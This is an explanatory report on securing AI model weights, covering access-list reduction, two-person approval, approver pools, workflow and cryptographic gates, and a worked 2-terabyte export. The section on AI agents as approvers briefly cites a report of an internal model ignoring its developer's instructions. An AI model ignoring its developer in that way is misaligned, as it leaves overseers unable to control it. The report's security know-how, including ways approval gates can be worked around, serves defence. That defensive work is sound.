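| 24 | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 83 | 8.0% | 0.3% |
| 248 | 22% | 2.6% |
| 500 | 39% | 9% |

Cutting the list from 500 to 50 makes at least one case about eight times less likely and at least two about 76 times less likely, so a short list and a second approver strengthen each other. The last column probably overstates the danger from two employees who became dishonest independently, since they would have to find each other and hold the right roles. The overstatement is small if one intelligence service has recruited both.

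The 0.1% rate is illustrative, and nobody has published a measured rate for AI developers. If the true rate were a tenth of that, 500 people would carry the risk that the table gives for 50. The comparison between a long list and a short one depends less on the assumed rate than any single percentage does.

The formula also assumes independence, meaning that one person's compromise makes nobody else's more or less likely. In practice, the same phishing campaign or flaw in laptop software can catch many people at once. If the average rate stays at 0.1%, this clustering makes a year with at least one case less likely, because the cases fall in fewer years. But it makes pairs more likely than the last column suggests. One attack could then give a thief both the requester's account and the approver's, so clustering weakens a two-person rule more than a rule that relies on each person separately.

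People also differ in risk, because attackers prefer administrators, who can reach more. Suppose that 50 of the 500 people are administrators with a 0.55% yearly chance each and the other 450 have 0.05%, which keeps the average at 0.1%. A developer that removed the 450 would still have a 24% yearly chance of at least one case, compared with 5% if everyone had the average risk. Cutting the headcount by 90% can therefore leave more than half of the risk in place if the people who are easiest to remove are also the least worth attacking.

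### Ways to shorten the list

Deleting copies is usually the easiest and most effective step. RAND calls for keeping all copies on a limited number of controlled and monitored systems as early as SL2, because many other controls depend on it. Old checkpoints need an expiry date and a named person responsible for any exception. Researchers may resist because they sometimes go back to old checkpoints, but one guarded archive serves that purpose better than a dozen drives.

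Developers can also split access by project, so that a team working on one model cannot read the weights of the others. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which concerns research ideas rather than weights, makes this compartmentalisation its central principle. Weights are easier to divide than ideas, because people can't memorise terabytes of data.

Tools that let staff do their work without receiving the weight files probably produce the largest lasting cut in the number of people with access. A team first lists the reasons people read weights, such as testing a model, training it further, studying its internal activity or repairing a failed run. It then builds a service for each purpose that loads the weights on a restricted machine and returns only the results. Shah and colleagues want such interfaces to support ordinary machine-learning work so that the developer can concentrate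 on hardening them. At SL3, RAND calls for code that handles the weights to offer only simple kinds of access and use as little outside software as possible.

These tools can fail in ways that a permission list doesn't show. If a service runs any code a researcher submits and lets that code write its output anywhere, the researcher can still read the weights. The service also needs a limit on how much it returns, and the engineers who maintain it stay on the permission list.

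Just-in-time access can replace standing access for the people who still need the files. Twenty-four people with standing access have 8,760 person-days of access a year. If each needs the files on 20 days a year, grants that expire daily reduce the total to 480. Expiring grants help mainly against stolen logins, because a dishonest employee can wait for a day when he has a good reason to ask.

Reviews catch access that people no longer need. They are most reliable when every permission expires after, say, 90 days unless its owner renews it and the log shows recent use. When someone changes role, a link to personnel records should remove their old permissions the same day, because managers forget to do it. Contractors' access needs an end date from the start. When someone leaves, the developer also has to change any shared password or key they knew. Google DeepMind's approach includes a dedicated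 team that continuously monitors who has access and how they use it, looking for unusual behaviour and for access it can withdraw.

A developer cannot remove its cloud partner's staff, but it may be able to keep them from reading the weights. Some processors and accelerators can run a program inside a hardware enclave, which encrypts data as it leaves the chip and isolates the program from other software on the machine. A server administrator would then see only encrypted weights. Shah and colleagues consider enclaves easier to use for serving a model than for training one, where they require larger changes to the infrastructure and make faults harder to trace. RAND judged in mid-2024 that the technology was not yet ready for production use, though the experts it interviewed overwhelmingly saw it as an important next step.

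Some experts RAND interviewed thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell sharply, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND itself thinks restricted interfaces ease much of the conflict between limiting access and staying productive. That seems right for researchers, who mostly need results, but it helps less with administrators, because somebody has to run the machines and the interfaces.

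Security technologist Bruce Schneier argues in *Protecting Against Leakers* that the best defence is to need fewer trusted people, and warns that two-person control can double staff costs. A developer that reduces the number of people with access to the weights before introducing two-person control will have fewer people to put under it.

### What happened when the NSA tried it

The U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) made the best-documented attempt to count and cut the people with access at the same time. According to government auditors, Edward Snowden, a contractor working as a system administrator in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from the agency's systems between August 2012 and May 2013. The press began publishing the material in June 2013.

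In August 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced that the agency was cutting its system administrators by about 90%, according to Reuters' *NSA to cut system administrators by 90 percent to limit data access* (2013). ITPro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators in wake of Prism scandal* reported a cut from about 1,000 people to 100. Alexander expected automation to replace them, and The Washington Times (2013) reported that the agency was moving its data to a cloud system. Dark Reading's *NSA Cuts 90% Of System Admin Jobs* (2013) reported that some experts doubted the remedy. With automation, whoever maintains the scripts acquires the combined powers of the people the scripts replaced.

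Alexander also introduced a two-person rule. An administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and server rooms stayed locked unless two people entered together. Alexander said the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix and the change would take time, according to a press account that Schneier quotes in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*.

In August 2016 the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General completed an audit, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives*, which examined seven of the 40 measures the NSA had begun after the leak. The auditors visited four sites. The NSA had carried out two of the seven measures properly. It had designed a tiered system for administrators' powers, and it had counted its administrators and withdrawn privileges from those who didn't need them.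 It had only partly put in place two-person access and stronger logins, and the auditors found unlocked server racks and equipment at three of the four sites. It had failed at the other three measures, including its attempts to reduce the numbers of privileged users and data transfer agents.

Before the cut, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access, meaning powers beyond those of an ordinary user. Officials said they had tracked it in a spreadsheet that they no longer had. Between July and September 2013, the agency removed some users' privileged access, a choice its own deputy chief information officer called arbitrary, and made them reapply with a justification. This gave the NSA a usable baseline, but the agency reported that baseline as a reduction. The number of privileged users rose steadily after re-enrolment began.

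The NSA had the same problem with data transfer agents, who are authorised to move files on removable media and are its closest counterpart to staff who can export weights. Their list had also been kept by hand and become corrupted. In January 2014 the agency required everyone who wanted the authority to request it, then declared success because it received fewer requests than an earlier estimate, which officials admitted they could not support. Approvals increased over the following 12 months. A missing list also makes a later theft harder to investigate. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, noted that it would help to know whether Harold Martin, a contractor accused of taking terabytes of NSA data, had ever appeared on either list.

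The NSA called its progress a good news story. It said that the urgency after the leak had forced it to act before planning, and that no set of measures could eliminate insider risk. The auditors accepted the last point, but thought the agency should have had a strategy with measurable goals. An NSA official had repeatedly told them that the agency cared more about acting than about assessing specific risks.

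The audit shows that an organisation with strong motives and ample money reported a cut it couldn't demonstrate, because it had no trustworthy starting count. It doesn't show whether Alexander cut system administrators by 90%, or whether having fewer privileged users would have meant fewer leaks. The government blacked out the figures before releasing the text, and privileged users are a wider group than system administrators, so the number of administrators could have fallen while the total rose. A developer can avoid the NSA's problem by saving a dated copy of the effective list before it removes anyone, and by reporting the same count, made the same way, to its board each quarter. If it makes people reapply for access, it also needs to cap approvals, since most applicants will have a plausible reason.

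### What developers disclose

No leading AI developer appears to publish how many people can reach its weights. Shah and colleagues say "many" and give no figure. A number alone would not be very useful. The invented developer could truthfully announce 24, but outsiders would need to know whether that count includes administrators, people who write job code and partner staff. Such definitions are already disputed, as in the disagreement over whom Anthropic counts as an authorised insider. The most informative figure would be the number of people, inside and outside the company, who could take a readable copy alone on a stated date. A developer with a working two-person rule should be able to report a number at or near zero and explain any exceptions.

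## Choosing which copies and exports need approval, and who approves

After a developer reduces the number of people who can access its model weights, the remaining people and programs still have to copy the files to do their jobs. Nobody can closely review every copy, so the developer has to choose which operations need a person's approval and find approvers who are in a position to refuse.

### Sorting the operations

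In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter on how Google limits its engineers' access, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues recommend classifying data and actions by the damage that wrongly granted access could do. In their example, nobody has permanent access to highly sensitive data. Weights belong in that class, but actions involving them vary greatly in risk. Copying weights to a contractor's storage account gives a thief another place to break into, whereas restarting a server that already held a copy does not.

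In most cases, a copy or export needs approval each time if it puts the weights in a new place or in front of a new person. Repeated operations need approval only once, as a class, if software can check the whole of each operation against a list that two people have already approved. The developer should forbid outright any operation that lacks a good enough business reason.

| Operation | Treatment | What the approvers check |
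|---|---|---|
| A person reads raw weights | Approval each time | Purpose, checkpoint, end time |
| Copy to a new destination | Approval each time | Who controls the destination, and whether an existing copy would do |
| Copy to removable media | Approval each time | The drive's serial number, its encryption, who carries it |
| Transfer to a partner or outside evaluator | Approval each time | The recipient's storage and staff, further copies, deletion date |
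| A person uses a wrapping key | Approval each time | Which checkpoint it unlocks, and on which machine |
| Any change to the approval rules | Approval each time, with the largest quorum | Who gains power from the change |
| Automated replication to listed inference servers | Approval once, as a class | The copying code and the destination list |
| Copy to a personal device or account | Forbidden | |
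| Copy to storage that anyone with a link can read | Forbidden | |

Approval to read weights should cover a session rather than each file. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described such a control in a 2025 report on its security measures. An employee who needs access to weights authenticates with a physical security key, gives a justification and gets a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then times out.

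The entry for wrapping keys doesn't cover the approved loading service. A wrapping key encrypts the keys that encrypt the weights, so a server needs it to load an encrypted model. The service can use the key on listed machines under its class approval, but a person or an unlisted program has to request approval.

Below the highest security levels, developers would probably lose little by banning removable media altogether. For SL5, however, a draft by Thiergart and colleagues caps the data that can leave a weight enclave, an isolated group of machines with direct access to the weights, and sends anything above the cap by encrypted physical media. Transfers by drive suit an approval process quite well, because each drive has a serial number and a person carries it. But Thiergart and colleagues concede that training one model across several sites may be infeasible under this rule.

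Transfers to partners and evaluators should go through the slowest approval process. Approvers should first ask whether the recipient could work on the developer's own machines instead. If not, the request should state who will hold the copy, how many more copies they may make, and by when they will delete them all. Anthropic's report lists the controls the company expects in partners' environments, including access approval for model deployments, and an approver can check a recipient's environment against a list like that. A lawyer may also need to decide whether the transfer legally counts as an export.

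Changes to the approval rules should themselves need approval, and it is easy to define those changes too narrowly. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval*, the documentation for a cloud database product, requires every policy to include a rule that changes to the policy itself need approval, and advises making that rule at least as strict as the others. The same rule covers changes to single sign-on, the shared login service, because whoever controls it controls who can log in as an approver. Resetting an approver's password or changing their email address also needs approval, and administrators cannot delete an approver's account while that person serves on an active policy. For weights, changes to the egress limit, the destination list, the logging settings and the approval gate's code should also need approval.

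Some copies are easy to overlook. When a program on an inference server crashes, the operating system may save the program's memory to disk for debugging, and that file can contain the weights. Restoring a backup to a different storage account puts the weights in a new location, even though the backup job was approved. A quantised version should carry the same restrictions as the original model. Size limits need to apply to the total each person has exported, because someone could otherwise avoid a per-request limit by splitting a large export into small ones.

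### Why routine copies need a different treatment

A hypothetical service with 2,000 servers, each reloading the weights once a week on average, would make about 12 loads an hour around the clock. If each load required two approvals, approvers would have to click 4,000 times a week on requests that look alike, and a thief could hide one malicious request a year among about 104,000 legitimate ones.

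Most of those approvals would also be worthless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that when a coding assistant asked users to approve each command and file change, they developed approval fatigue and stopped paying close attention to what they approved. People approving a stranger's server restarts are unlikely to do better, since those users were approving actions on their own work, which they presumably cared about.

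With class approval, people review the software that makes the copies instead of each copy. Google has run its own services on this principle for years. *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the steps, with Borg being the system that runs Google's programs, hundreds of thousands of jobs at a time. An engineer other than the author reviews each change to the code. An isolated build system turns the reviewed code into a program and signs a record of what went into it. When someone tries to start the program under an identity that can reach sensitive data, Borg checks the record against a policy for that identity and refuses to start a job that does not comply. The settings go through the same review as the code, so an engineer can't redirect an approved program with a command-line option. A separate process checks running jobs against the current policy at least once a day.

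For weights, reviewers would check the copying program and the list of destinations. Only the program's own identity could read the stored weights, and a second person would have to approve adding a server to the list. Google's engineers treat code review as a form of multi-party authorization because no individual can submit a change alone, and here it would largely replace a quorum.

The destination list needs to name specific machines, or at least a group whose membership also takes two people to change. An entry such as "any machine in this cloud account" lets whoever can add machines to the account decide where the weights can go. The class approval should also name the model, so that a program approved to copy last year's model isn't automatically approved to copy next year's.

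A reviewed pipeline will not cover everything. The British bank Monzo (2023) makes infrastructure changes through a pipeline whose contents other engineers have reviewed, but found that some changes, often during incidents, had no automated process yet. For those, it wanted pairs of engineers to temporarily raise their privileges together. A developer can likewise send routine weight operations through a pipeline and require paired access for the rest, treating repeated requests for paired access as a sign that the pipeline lacks a feature. Google acknowledges that human review before deployment is a poor fit for iterative machine-learning work, and relies on unspecified alternative controls for it. Thiergart and colleagues address this by banning interactive coding inside weight enclaves and letting researchers run unreviewed experiments elsewhere on the protected network.

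Small additions to a destination list can each look reasonable and still produce a list that nobody would have approved as a whole. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a generic AI developer reconstructed from public documents. The documents described the systems that enforce access rules but did not identify who writes the rules, and code review covered each change separately rather than the accumulated result. Companies may well have someone responsible for the rules whom they don't name publicly. Even so, it would take little effort to have one named person reread the whole list every quarter and justify each entry again.

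### What to forbid

Some copies should be impossible to request, because an approver who is tired, frightened or bribed may allow a bad one. The list of forbidden copies should be short and have no exceptions. It should include copies to personal devices and accounts, and to any storage that opens to whoever holds a link, since Meta's download link for LLaMA worked for people Meta had never approved. Most developers could also forbid unencrypted copies outside approved machines.

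If a developer later needs an operation that it has forbidden, it should have to change the rule first, with the quorum required for rule changes, and only then consider the request. This takes longer and makes people discuss whether to allow the operation in general when no particular colleague is waiting for an answer.

### Who can approve

The requester should never count toward the required number of approvals. Products differ on this, so two developers that both claim to require "two approvals" may have different protection. Snowflake requires two approvals by default, but it also counts the requester's own vote by default if she is on the list of approvers, so only one other person has to approve. In software from North Pole Security, the requester cannot vote but automatically counts as the first approver, so a setting of two requires only one colleague. Oracle's *Advanced Access Requests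 Can't Be Approved by the Requester* describes a stricter rule, under which people who approve others' requests cannot approve requests they submit, whether for themselves or for someone else. A developer should adopt this rule and extend it to the person who will receive the copy, who could otherwise ask a colleague to submit the request and then approve it herself.

At least one approver should come from outside the requester's reporting line. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel comfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager, a senior engineer or someone standing over their desk. Before building any approval system, they advise checking that the technology and the social dynamics allow people to refuse requests. They consider the system of little value if people can't.

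However, an approver from outside the requester's team may not understand the request. A security officer who has never trained a model may not know whether it makes sense to ask for the full weights of a half-finished checkpoint, whereas the requester's teammate would know at once. Requiring one approver from the team and one from security solves most of this problem. The teammate judges whether the work needs the copy, and the security officer, who has a different boss, judges the destination. The draft SL5 standard would also require one of the approvers to be a specially vetted custodian.

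According to Barrett and colleagues, approvers can be much more confident about what they are authorising when a request covers one small, well-defined action than when it grants membership of a powerful group. They also recommend that the reason for a request include a reference that software can look up, such as a ticket number. If the reason is free text, a requester can write "debugging" every time, and a program can't check whether that is true.

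Refusing requests should not count against an approver in performance reviews, and nobody should rank approvers by speed. Snowflake ends a request as soon as one approver rejects it, but the requester may be able to file again and hope for a more agreeable approver. The next approver should therefore see earlier refusals and the reasons for them. For approvers who feel unable to refuse at the time, Barrett and colleagues suggest letting them refer an approval to a security or investigations team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of all approvals.

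Approval duties should rotate. A note by the U.S. standards agency NIST, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in their draft, recommends that organisations consider rotation as a way to reduce collusion. Rotation does little if the requester can see the schedule and wait for an accomplice's turn, so the gate should choose the approver at random. Suppose a request needs one approval and one of the five approvers is an accomplice. A requester who picks the approver always succeeds, while random choice cuts his chance to one in five. But if he can freely withdraw and resubmit, his chance over ten attempts rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The gate therefore has to keep the same approver for a resubmitted request, or count withdrawals and report them.

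### The arithmetic of a pool of five

Take five approvers, none of them the requester, and suppose each answers within 15 minutes with probability 0.6. The chance that at least one answers follows the formula for the yearly risk of theft, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, with p = 0.6 and n = 5. Subtracting the chance that exactly one answers gives

P(at least two) = 1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴.

If five approvers each have an independent 60% chance of answering in time, the chance that nobody answers is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, and the chance that exactly one does is 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴, or 7.7%. The chance of getting at least one approval in time is therefore 99%, and the chance of getting at least two is 91%.

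The same formulas give an attacker's chance of getting enough approvals. Suppose he already controls the requester's account, and each approver's account has a 1% chance of being compromised (p = 0.01). He then has at least one compromised approver 4.9% of the time and at least two about 0.1% of the time. Requiring the second approval makes his success about 50 times less likely and lowers the honest requester's chance of prompt approval by eight percentage points. Both assumed probabilities are illustrative, but the comparison would be similar for any small chance of compromise.

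| Rule | Approval arrives within 15 minutes | Attacker finds enough compromised approvers |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 99% | 4.9% |
| Any two of five | 91% | 0.10% |
| Any three of five | 68% | 0.001% |
| One from a group of three and one from a group of two | 79% | 0.06% |
| Any two of eight | 99% | 0.27% |
| One from each of two groups of five | 98% | 0.24% |

Splitting the same five people into a research group and a security group makes approval considerably slower, because the security group has only two members and both may be busy. Putting five people in each group nearly eliminates the wait, but the developer then has to train and vet ten people. Separate groups also have an advantage that the table doesn't show, since a dishonest requester probably has fewer friends in the group they don't belong to.

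When one of five approvers makes a request, only the other four can approve it, and two approvals arrive in time only 82% of the time. Choosing approvers at random causes more delay. If the gate sends a request to one person chosen at random, an answer comes within 15 minutes 60% of the time, which is tolerable for a transfer to a partner but probably not for a failed training run. Sending it to three people chosen at random raises that to 94%, but a lone accomplice is among the three in 60% of cases. Where the choice of approver matters most, it is better to require two approvals and accept the delay.

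The figure of 0.6 also doesn't account for the time of day. If all five approvers live in one time zone and each has a 10% chance of answering in time at night, at least two will do so only 8% of the time. The developer needs approvers in other time zones or a paid on-call rota. Otherwise, engineers will ask for exceptions with good reason.

Pools also shrink without anyone noticing. If two of the five approvers change jobs but stay on the list, both approvals must come from the remaining three, and the chance of a prompt approval falls from 91% to 65%. AWS's *Create an approval team* requires at least three approvers and two approvals for its cloud approval service. AWS changes the approver list only with the team's agreement and classes an approver as inactive after two sessions without a response. In March 2026 it added test approvals, which AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval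 team baselining* (2026) recommends running every 90 days to confirm that approvers are reachable. A developer could run such tests both during the day and at night, and use the measured response rate in place of the guess of 0.6.

### Shared devices and shared logins

Like the yearly risk figures, the attacker's figures assume independence. Suppose instead that half of each account's 1% chance of compromise comes from failures in a shared system, such as the login service or the software that manages the company's laptops, and that such a failure exposes every account. If an attacker holds the requester's account, there is then a 50% chance that he got it through the shared system and has all five approvers' accounts as well.

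His chance of finding two compromised approvers rises from 0.1% to 50%. Requiring a third approver, or all five, barely changes that. Even if shared failures cause only a tenth of compromises, the chance is about 10%, a hundred times higher than if compromises were independent. So before adding another approver, a developer should ask what an attacker could control after a single break-in.

Barrett and colleagues identify a key weakness of multi-party authorization in large organisations, which is that all the parties use the same centrally managed workstations. The classic remedy is to give people a second, more trusted workstation, but they found this expensive and hard to sustain once management's attention had moved on. They recommend a hardened phone instead. Anyone who makes a risky request from a desktop computer must also confirm it on the phone, which shows what the request is. This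 stops an attacker who controls the desktops but not a dishonest employee, who would confirm his own request, so they also require a second person's approval.

For weights, it also makes sense to ask approvers to confirm on a separate device, such as a phone. This helps only if the phones and laptops have different administrators who use different management systems. If one team can push software to every laptop and phone in the company, an attacker needs to compromise only that team.

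A shared login service is harder to avoid, because approval products usually rely on one. AWS has customers choose approvers from the users of IAM Identity Center, its login service. Someone who could reset passwords and security devices there could probably act as several approvers in turn. Snowflake's rule that such resets need approval reduces this risk. A developer can reduce it further by having each approver register a hardware security key directly with the approval gate, so that a login alone isn't enough to approve a request.

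### AI agents as requesters and approvers

AI agents now do much of the engineering at some AI developers, so agents will often need checkpoints moved. Anthropic says Claude writes about 80% of the code merged into its codebase, while human engineers set the direction and keep final approval.

Letting agents file requests seems sensible. An agent that has just prepared a job can enter the exact checkpoint and destination without a typing error. If the rules bar agents from asking, their human supervisors will paste in the requests, and the log will show a person who may not have read what she submitted. Most of what agents do shouldn't need a request. The SL5 draft keeps AI-run experiments outside the weight enclaves, and an agent that starts an approved replication job acts under the class approval.

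One engineer might make two requests a month, but fifty agents under her direction could make hundreds, and approvers would go back to approving requests without reading them. Each agent should have its own identity, a request limit, and a named person responsible for it. Neither that person nor anyone else who can instruct the agent should be able to approve its requests. Otherwise, one person could tell an agent to request an export and then approve it herself.

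Whether to let an agent approve requests is a harder question. An agent reads the hundredth request as carefully as the first, is available at any hour and can't be pressured by a senior colleague who threatens its career. Code review provides some evidence that this diligence helps. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of code changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company began running AI review on nearly all of them. However, Anthropic sells the tool, and the figure doesn't show how many serious faults the reviewers caught or whether they would notice a dishonest export. Anthropic also doesn't let the tool approve changes, which it describes as "still a human call".

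The case against using AI agents as approvers is stronger. Barrett and colleagues count the risk of disciplinary action among the things that deter dishonest employees, and an agent faces no such risk. Whoever can change an agent's instructions also controls its vote, so if an administrator and an agent are the two approvers, one person may control both approvals. Five copies of the same model are no better than one, because they are likely to make the same mistakes, and the shared-login calculation applies to them in full. When the weights belong to the agent's own model or its successor, the developer would be relying on the judgment of the system it is trying to contain. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reported in July 2026 on two OpenAI disclosures of misbehaviour by internal models, one of which had ignored the company's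 instructions. Snowflake already bars service accounts, which programs use, from serving as approvers.

An agent can still be allowed to reject a request, or to hold it until a person has looked at a discrepancy. This adds a check without removing a human, and a wrong rejection causes at worst a delay, provided that people can overrule it through the normal quorum. Human approvers should read the request before they see the agent's opinion, because Carlucci and colleagues list automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's judgment, among the ways that code review can weaken.

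Agents also weaken two-person review of the replication code. In Google's process, an engineer other than the author approves each change, so two people are involved. If an agent writes the change and one engineer approves it, only one person is involved. When an agent writes a change to the copying program, the destination list or the gate's own code, the developer should require two human reviewers, neither of whom directed the agent.

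## Building the approval gate and taking an export through it

After deciding which copies need approval and who can give it, a developer needs a system that blocks access to the weights until the approvals arrive. Thiergart and colleagues accept two designs for the approval gate in their draft SL5 standard. In a workflow gate, software collects the approvals and then issues a temporary credential that opens the storage. In a cryptographic gate, the developer keeps the weights encrypted and a quorum has to release the key. The designs stop different attackers, so a developer with valuable weights probably needs both.

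### The workflow gate

With a workflow gate, nobody has standing permission to read the stored weights. Once enough approvers agree to a request, the gate issues a credential, a short message signed with the gate's key. The storage system checks the signature and serves the files. The credential should state which files it opens, which program may use it, where the copy may go and when it expires.

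A credential that works for anyone who holds it has the same fault as Meta's download link for LLaMA. Barrett and colleagues suggest a narrower token for sending configuration files to web servers, which a central service signs for one server and a limited period. The server checks the token with the service's public key. They also recommend building that service separately from the program that sends the files, so that one bug is unlikely to affect both. For weights, the same separation would keep the program that copies them from issuing its own permission.

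Barrett and colleagues prefer small tools that do one job to general login sessions, partly because the tools produce more useful logs. An export tool that accepts only a list of files and a destination records exactly what it copied. A login session records only that someone logged in, unless other software records the typed commands, and a knowledgeable insider can get around most software of that kind.

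The approval gate in Snowflake's database product doesn't use a credential. Kawabata (2026), in *Snowflake's Multi-party Approval is now generally available*, tested it on a trial account for the Japanese consultancy Classmethod. The database blocks a protected command and returns a request number. The requester adds a justification, an approver votes, and the requester then runs the same command again within three days. A command that differs by one digit counts as a new request.

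One of Kawabata's results suggests that matching the text of a command isn't enough. After Kawabata changed the rules to allow self-approval, a command ran without any votes. Kawabata couldn't establish why, but thought an earlier approval for the same command might still have been valid. If so, an approval for one copy of a model could also allow a second, identical copy. A weights gate should give each request a unique number, include it in the credential, and have the storage system accept each number only once.

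Cloud providers' approval services don't yet cover the most common case, an ordinary copy from cloud storage. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists the operations that its service can protect, which involve only access to locked backup vaults and the root certificates of a payment service. A developer that keeps checkpoints in cloud storage therefore has to build its own gate or buy one.

The main weakness of a workflow gate is that the storage system trusts it, so anyone who steals the gate's signing key can issue credentials without an approver. A developer can reduce this risk by attaching the approvers' own signatures to the credential and having the storage system count them, as software that uses The Update Framework does with signatures on an update. This still doesn't stop a storage administrator who can read the disks directly.

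### The cryptographic gate

A cryptographic gate makes the files useless to a storage administrator who doesn't have the key. The developer encrypts the model with a data key, encrypts the data key with a wrapping key, and keeps the wrapping key in an HSM, where only a quorum can use it. A 2-terabyte model needs just one 256-bit data key, so the quorum has to guard only 32 bytes. AWS's HSMs support this arrangement because they can require a quorum to unwrap a key.

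A hardware security module (HSM) checks that enough approvers have signed, but it can't check where the files are going or why, so the developer has to include the destination and purpose in what the approvers sign. The HSM also stops protecting the files once the receiving machine has the key.

Attestation can narrow that gap. A processor with this feature computes a fingerprint of the software as it starts and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The key service releases the data key only if the fingerprint matches one on its list of approved software. Thiergart and colleagues want AI accelerators to prove their identity and configuration in this way without relying on the server around them. They note that current chips fall short. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected mode of the server's main processor, and the makers don't claim that their chips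 resist physical attacks. Current chips also can't prevent an attacker from combining permitted operations in a way that leaks data.

Attestation proves what a machine is running, but not that anyone agreed to send it the weights, so an export still needs a second person's approval. The quorum also has to control the list of approved software, because anyone who could add an entry alone could get the key released to their own program.

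| Attacker | Workflow gate alone | Cryptographic gate alone |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with an ordinary account | Needs approvers to agree | Needs approvers to agree |
| Storage administrator, or thief with a backup disk | Can read the files | Gets unreadable files |
| Administrator of the gate's software | Can issue a credential | Still needs the quorum |
| Someone who controls the receiving machine | Gets the weights | Gets the weights, unless attestation rejects the machine |

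### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

The receiving machine is a bigger problem when it belongs to someone else. Some customers want to run a developer's model on their own servers or in a cloud within their own country, and after that the developer has only a contract to rely on. OPAQUE, a company that sells hardware-isolated computing, released an open standard for this situation in September 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how the standard, called the Weight Custody Manifest, releases a key:

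1. The program that needs the weights asks a key broker for a challenge, a value that the broker will accept only once.
2. The server's processor, and the accelerator if the developer requires it, sign evidence that ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running program and a temporary encryption key.
3. The broker checks the signatures and the certificates behind them, whether anyone has revoked those certificates, and whether the evidence is recent.
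4. If everything matches the conditions that the developer signed, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only that running program can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The challenge keeps someone from submitting old evidence for a machine that has since changed. The developer can also withdraw access later, though a program that already holds the key could probably keep using it until the program restarts.

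OPAQUE says that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public test cases check the protocol's logic against made-up certificates and skip the accelerator's cryptographic checks, so a developer that passes them all still has to test the exchange on the machines it plans to use. OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. This helps outsiders confirm that the published program matches its source code, but it doesn't show that the hardware checks work.

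Better testing also wouldn't help if an attacker extracted the signing key from a chip, because the broker couldn't distinguish the attacker's evidence from genuine evidence. Researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips, and OPAQUE refers users to that research. The customer has the hardware in its building, so the standard should work better against a customer's curious administrator than against an intelligence service that can take a server apart.

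The process that Pogorelec describes checks machines, not people. A developer that wants a two-person rule must require a quorum to use the key that signs the conditions, because otherwise one employee with that key could approve a new destination alone.

### A 2-terabyte export, from request to log review

Suppose a developer wants to serve a 2-terabyte model from a second data centre that it owns. The site isn't on the developer's list of approved destinations, so the copy needs one approver from research and one from security. The developer uses both designs, so a workflow gate collects approvals and an HSM at each site holds wrapping keys. The model is stored as 400 encrypted files of 5 gigabytes each. The people and times below are also invented.

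Ines, an infrastructure engineer, files the request at 10:00 on Tuesday.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request number | 2117 |
| Files | The hash of a manifest that lists all 400 files |
| Destination | One storage account, and the fingerprint of the second site's HSM key |
| Purpose | The ticket for opening service at the second site |
| Copies allowed | One |
| Expiry | File transfer from 22:00 on Tuesday to 06:00 on Wednesday; key release by noon on Wednesday |
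| Review of the new copy | After 90 days |

A hash is a digital fingerprint of a file that changes if even one bit of the file changes. Naming the model by hash matters because anyone with write access can give a secret model's files the names of an old model's files. The manifest lists a hash for every file, so the manifest's own hash covers the whole model. NVIDIA uses the OpenSSF Model Signing standard, which is similar in that one signature covers a manifest of the weights and the supporting files a model needs. In this example, the hashes cover the encrypted files, so the second site can check the files before it has the key.

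Ines selects the model from the developer's register, and the gate fills in the hash. Approvers still need evidence that this hash belongs to the model named in the register. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends that a model's producer sign tamper-proof claims about it, which ties the producer's identity to the claims. Here, the training team signed a statement linking the hash to the model when it encrypted the files.

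The gate automatically rejects a request if the hash isn't in the register, the transfer window is too long or the rules forbid the destination. It doesn't fully explain every rejection. Barrett and colleagues warn that detailed explanations can help a malicious person work out the policy and write a request that passes, and suggest giving most users a code to take to the support team.

Request 2117 passes, and the gate sends it to Paul in research and Ruth in security. Paul opens the ticket and confirms that this is the version due to launch, and that the site can't use a smaller one. Ruth looks up the owner of the storage account in the company's inventory, because the request contains only what Ines entered. She also checks that the second site limits outgoing data at least as strictly as the first. Then she phones Marek, who is responsible for the weights at the second site, using the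 number in the staff directory. Marek reads out the fingerprint of his site's HSM key, and Ruth compares it with the one in the request. This is her most important check, because if the fingerprint in the request belonged to an attacker's key, the first site's HSM would encrypt the data key for the attacker.

Paul approves at 10:40 and Ruth at 11:15. Each has a hardware security key, a small device that holds a private key and signs only when its owner touches it. The gate computes a single digest covering every field in the request, and both devices sign it. If anyone changes the destination or extends the window by an hour, the digest changes and both signatures become invalid. The devices have no screens, so Paul and Ruth read the request on their phones before they sign.

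At 22:00, the gate gives the transfer program a credential for the 400 files, so Ines never handles the files or the credential. A network engineer with no role in running the gate checks the request number and switches on a dedicated line between the sites. Thiergart and colleagues would require such a line to have at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one maker's product wouldn't expose the traffic. At 1 gigabit per second, the two terabytes take 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Each file takes 40 seconds, so a broken connection wastes little time. With overhead, the transfer ends shortly before 03:00.

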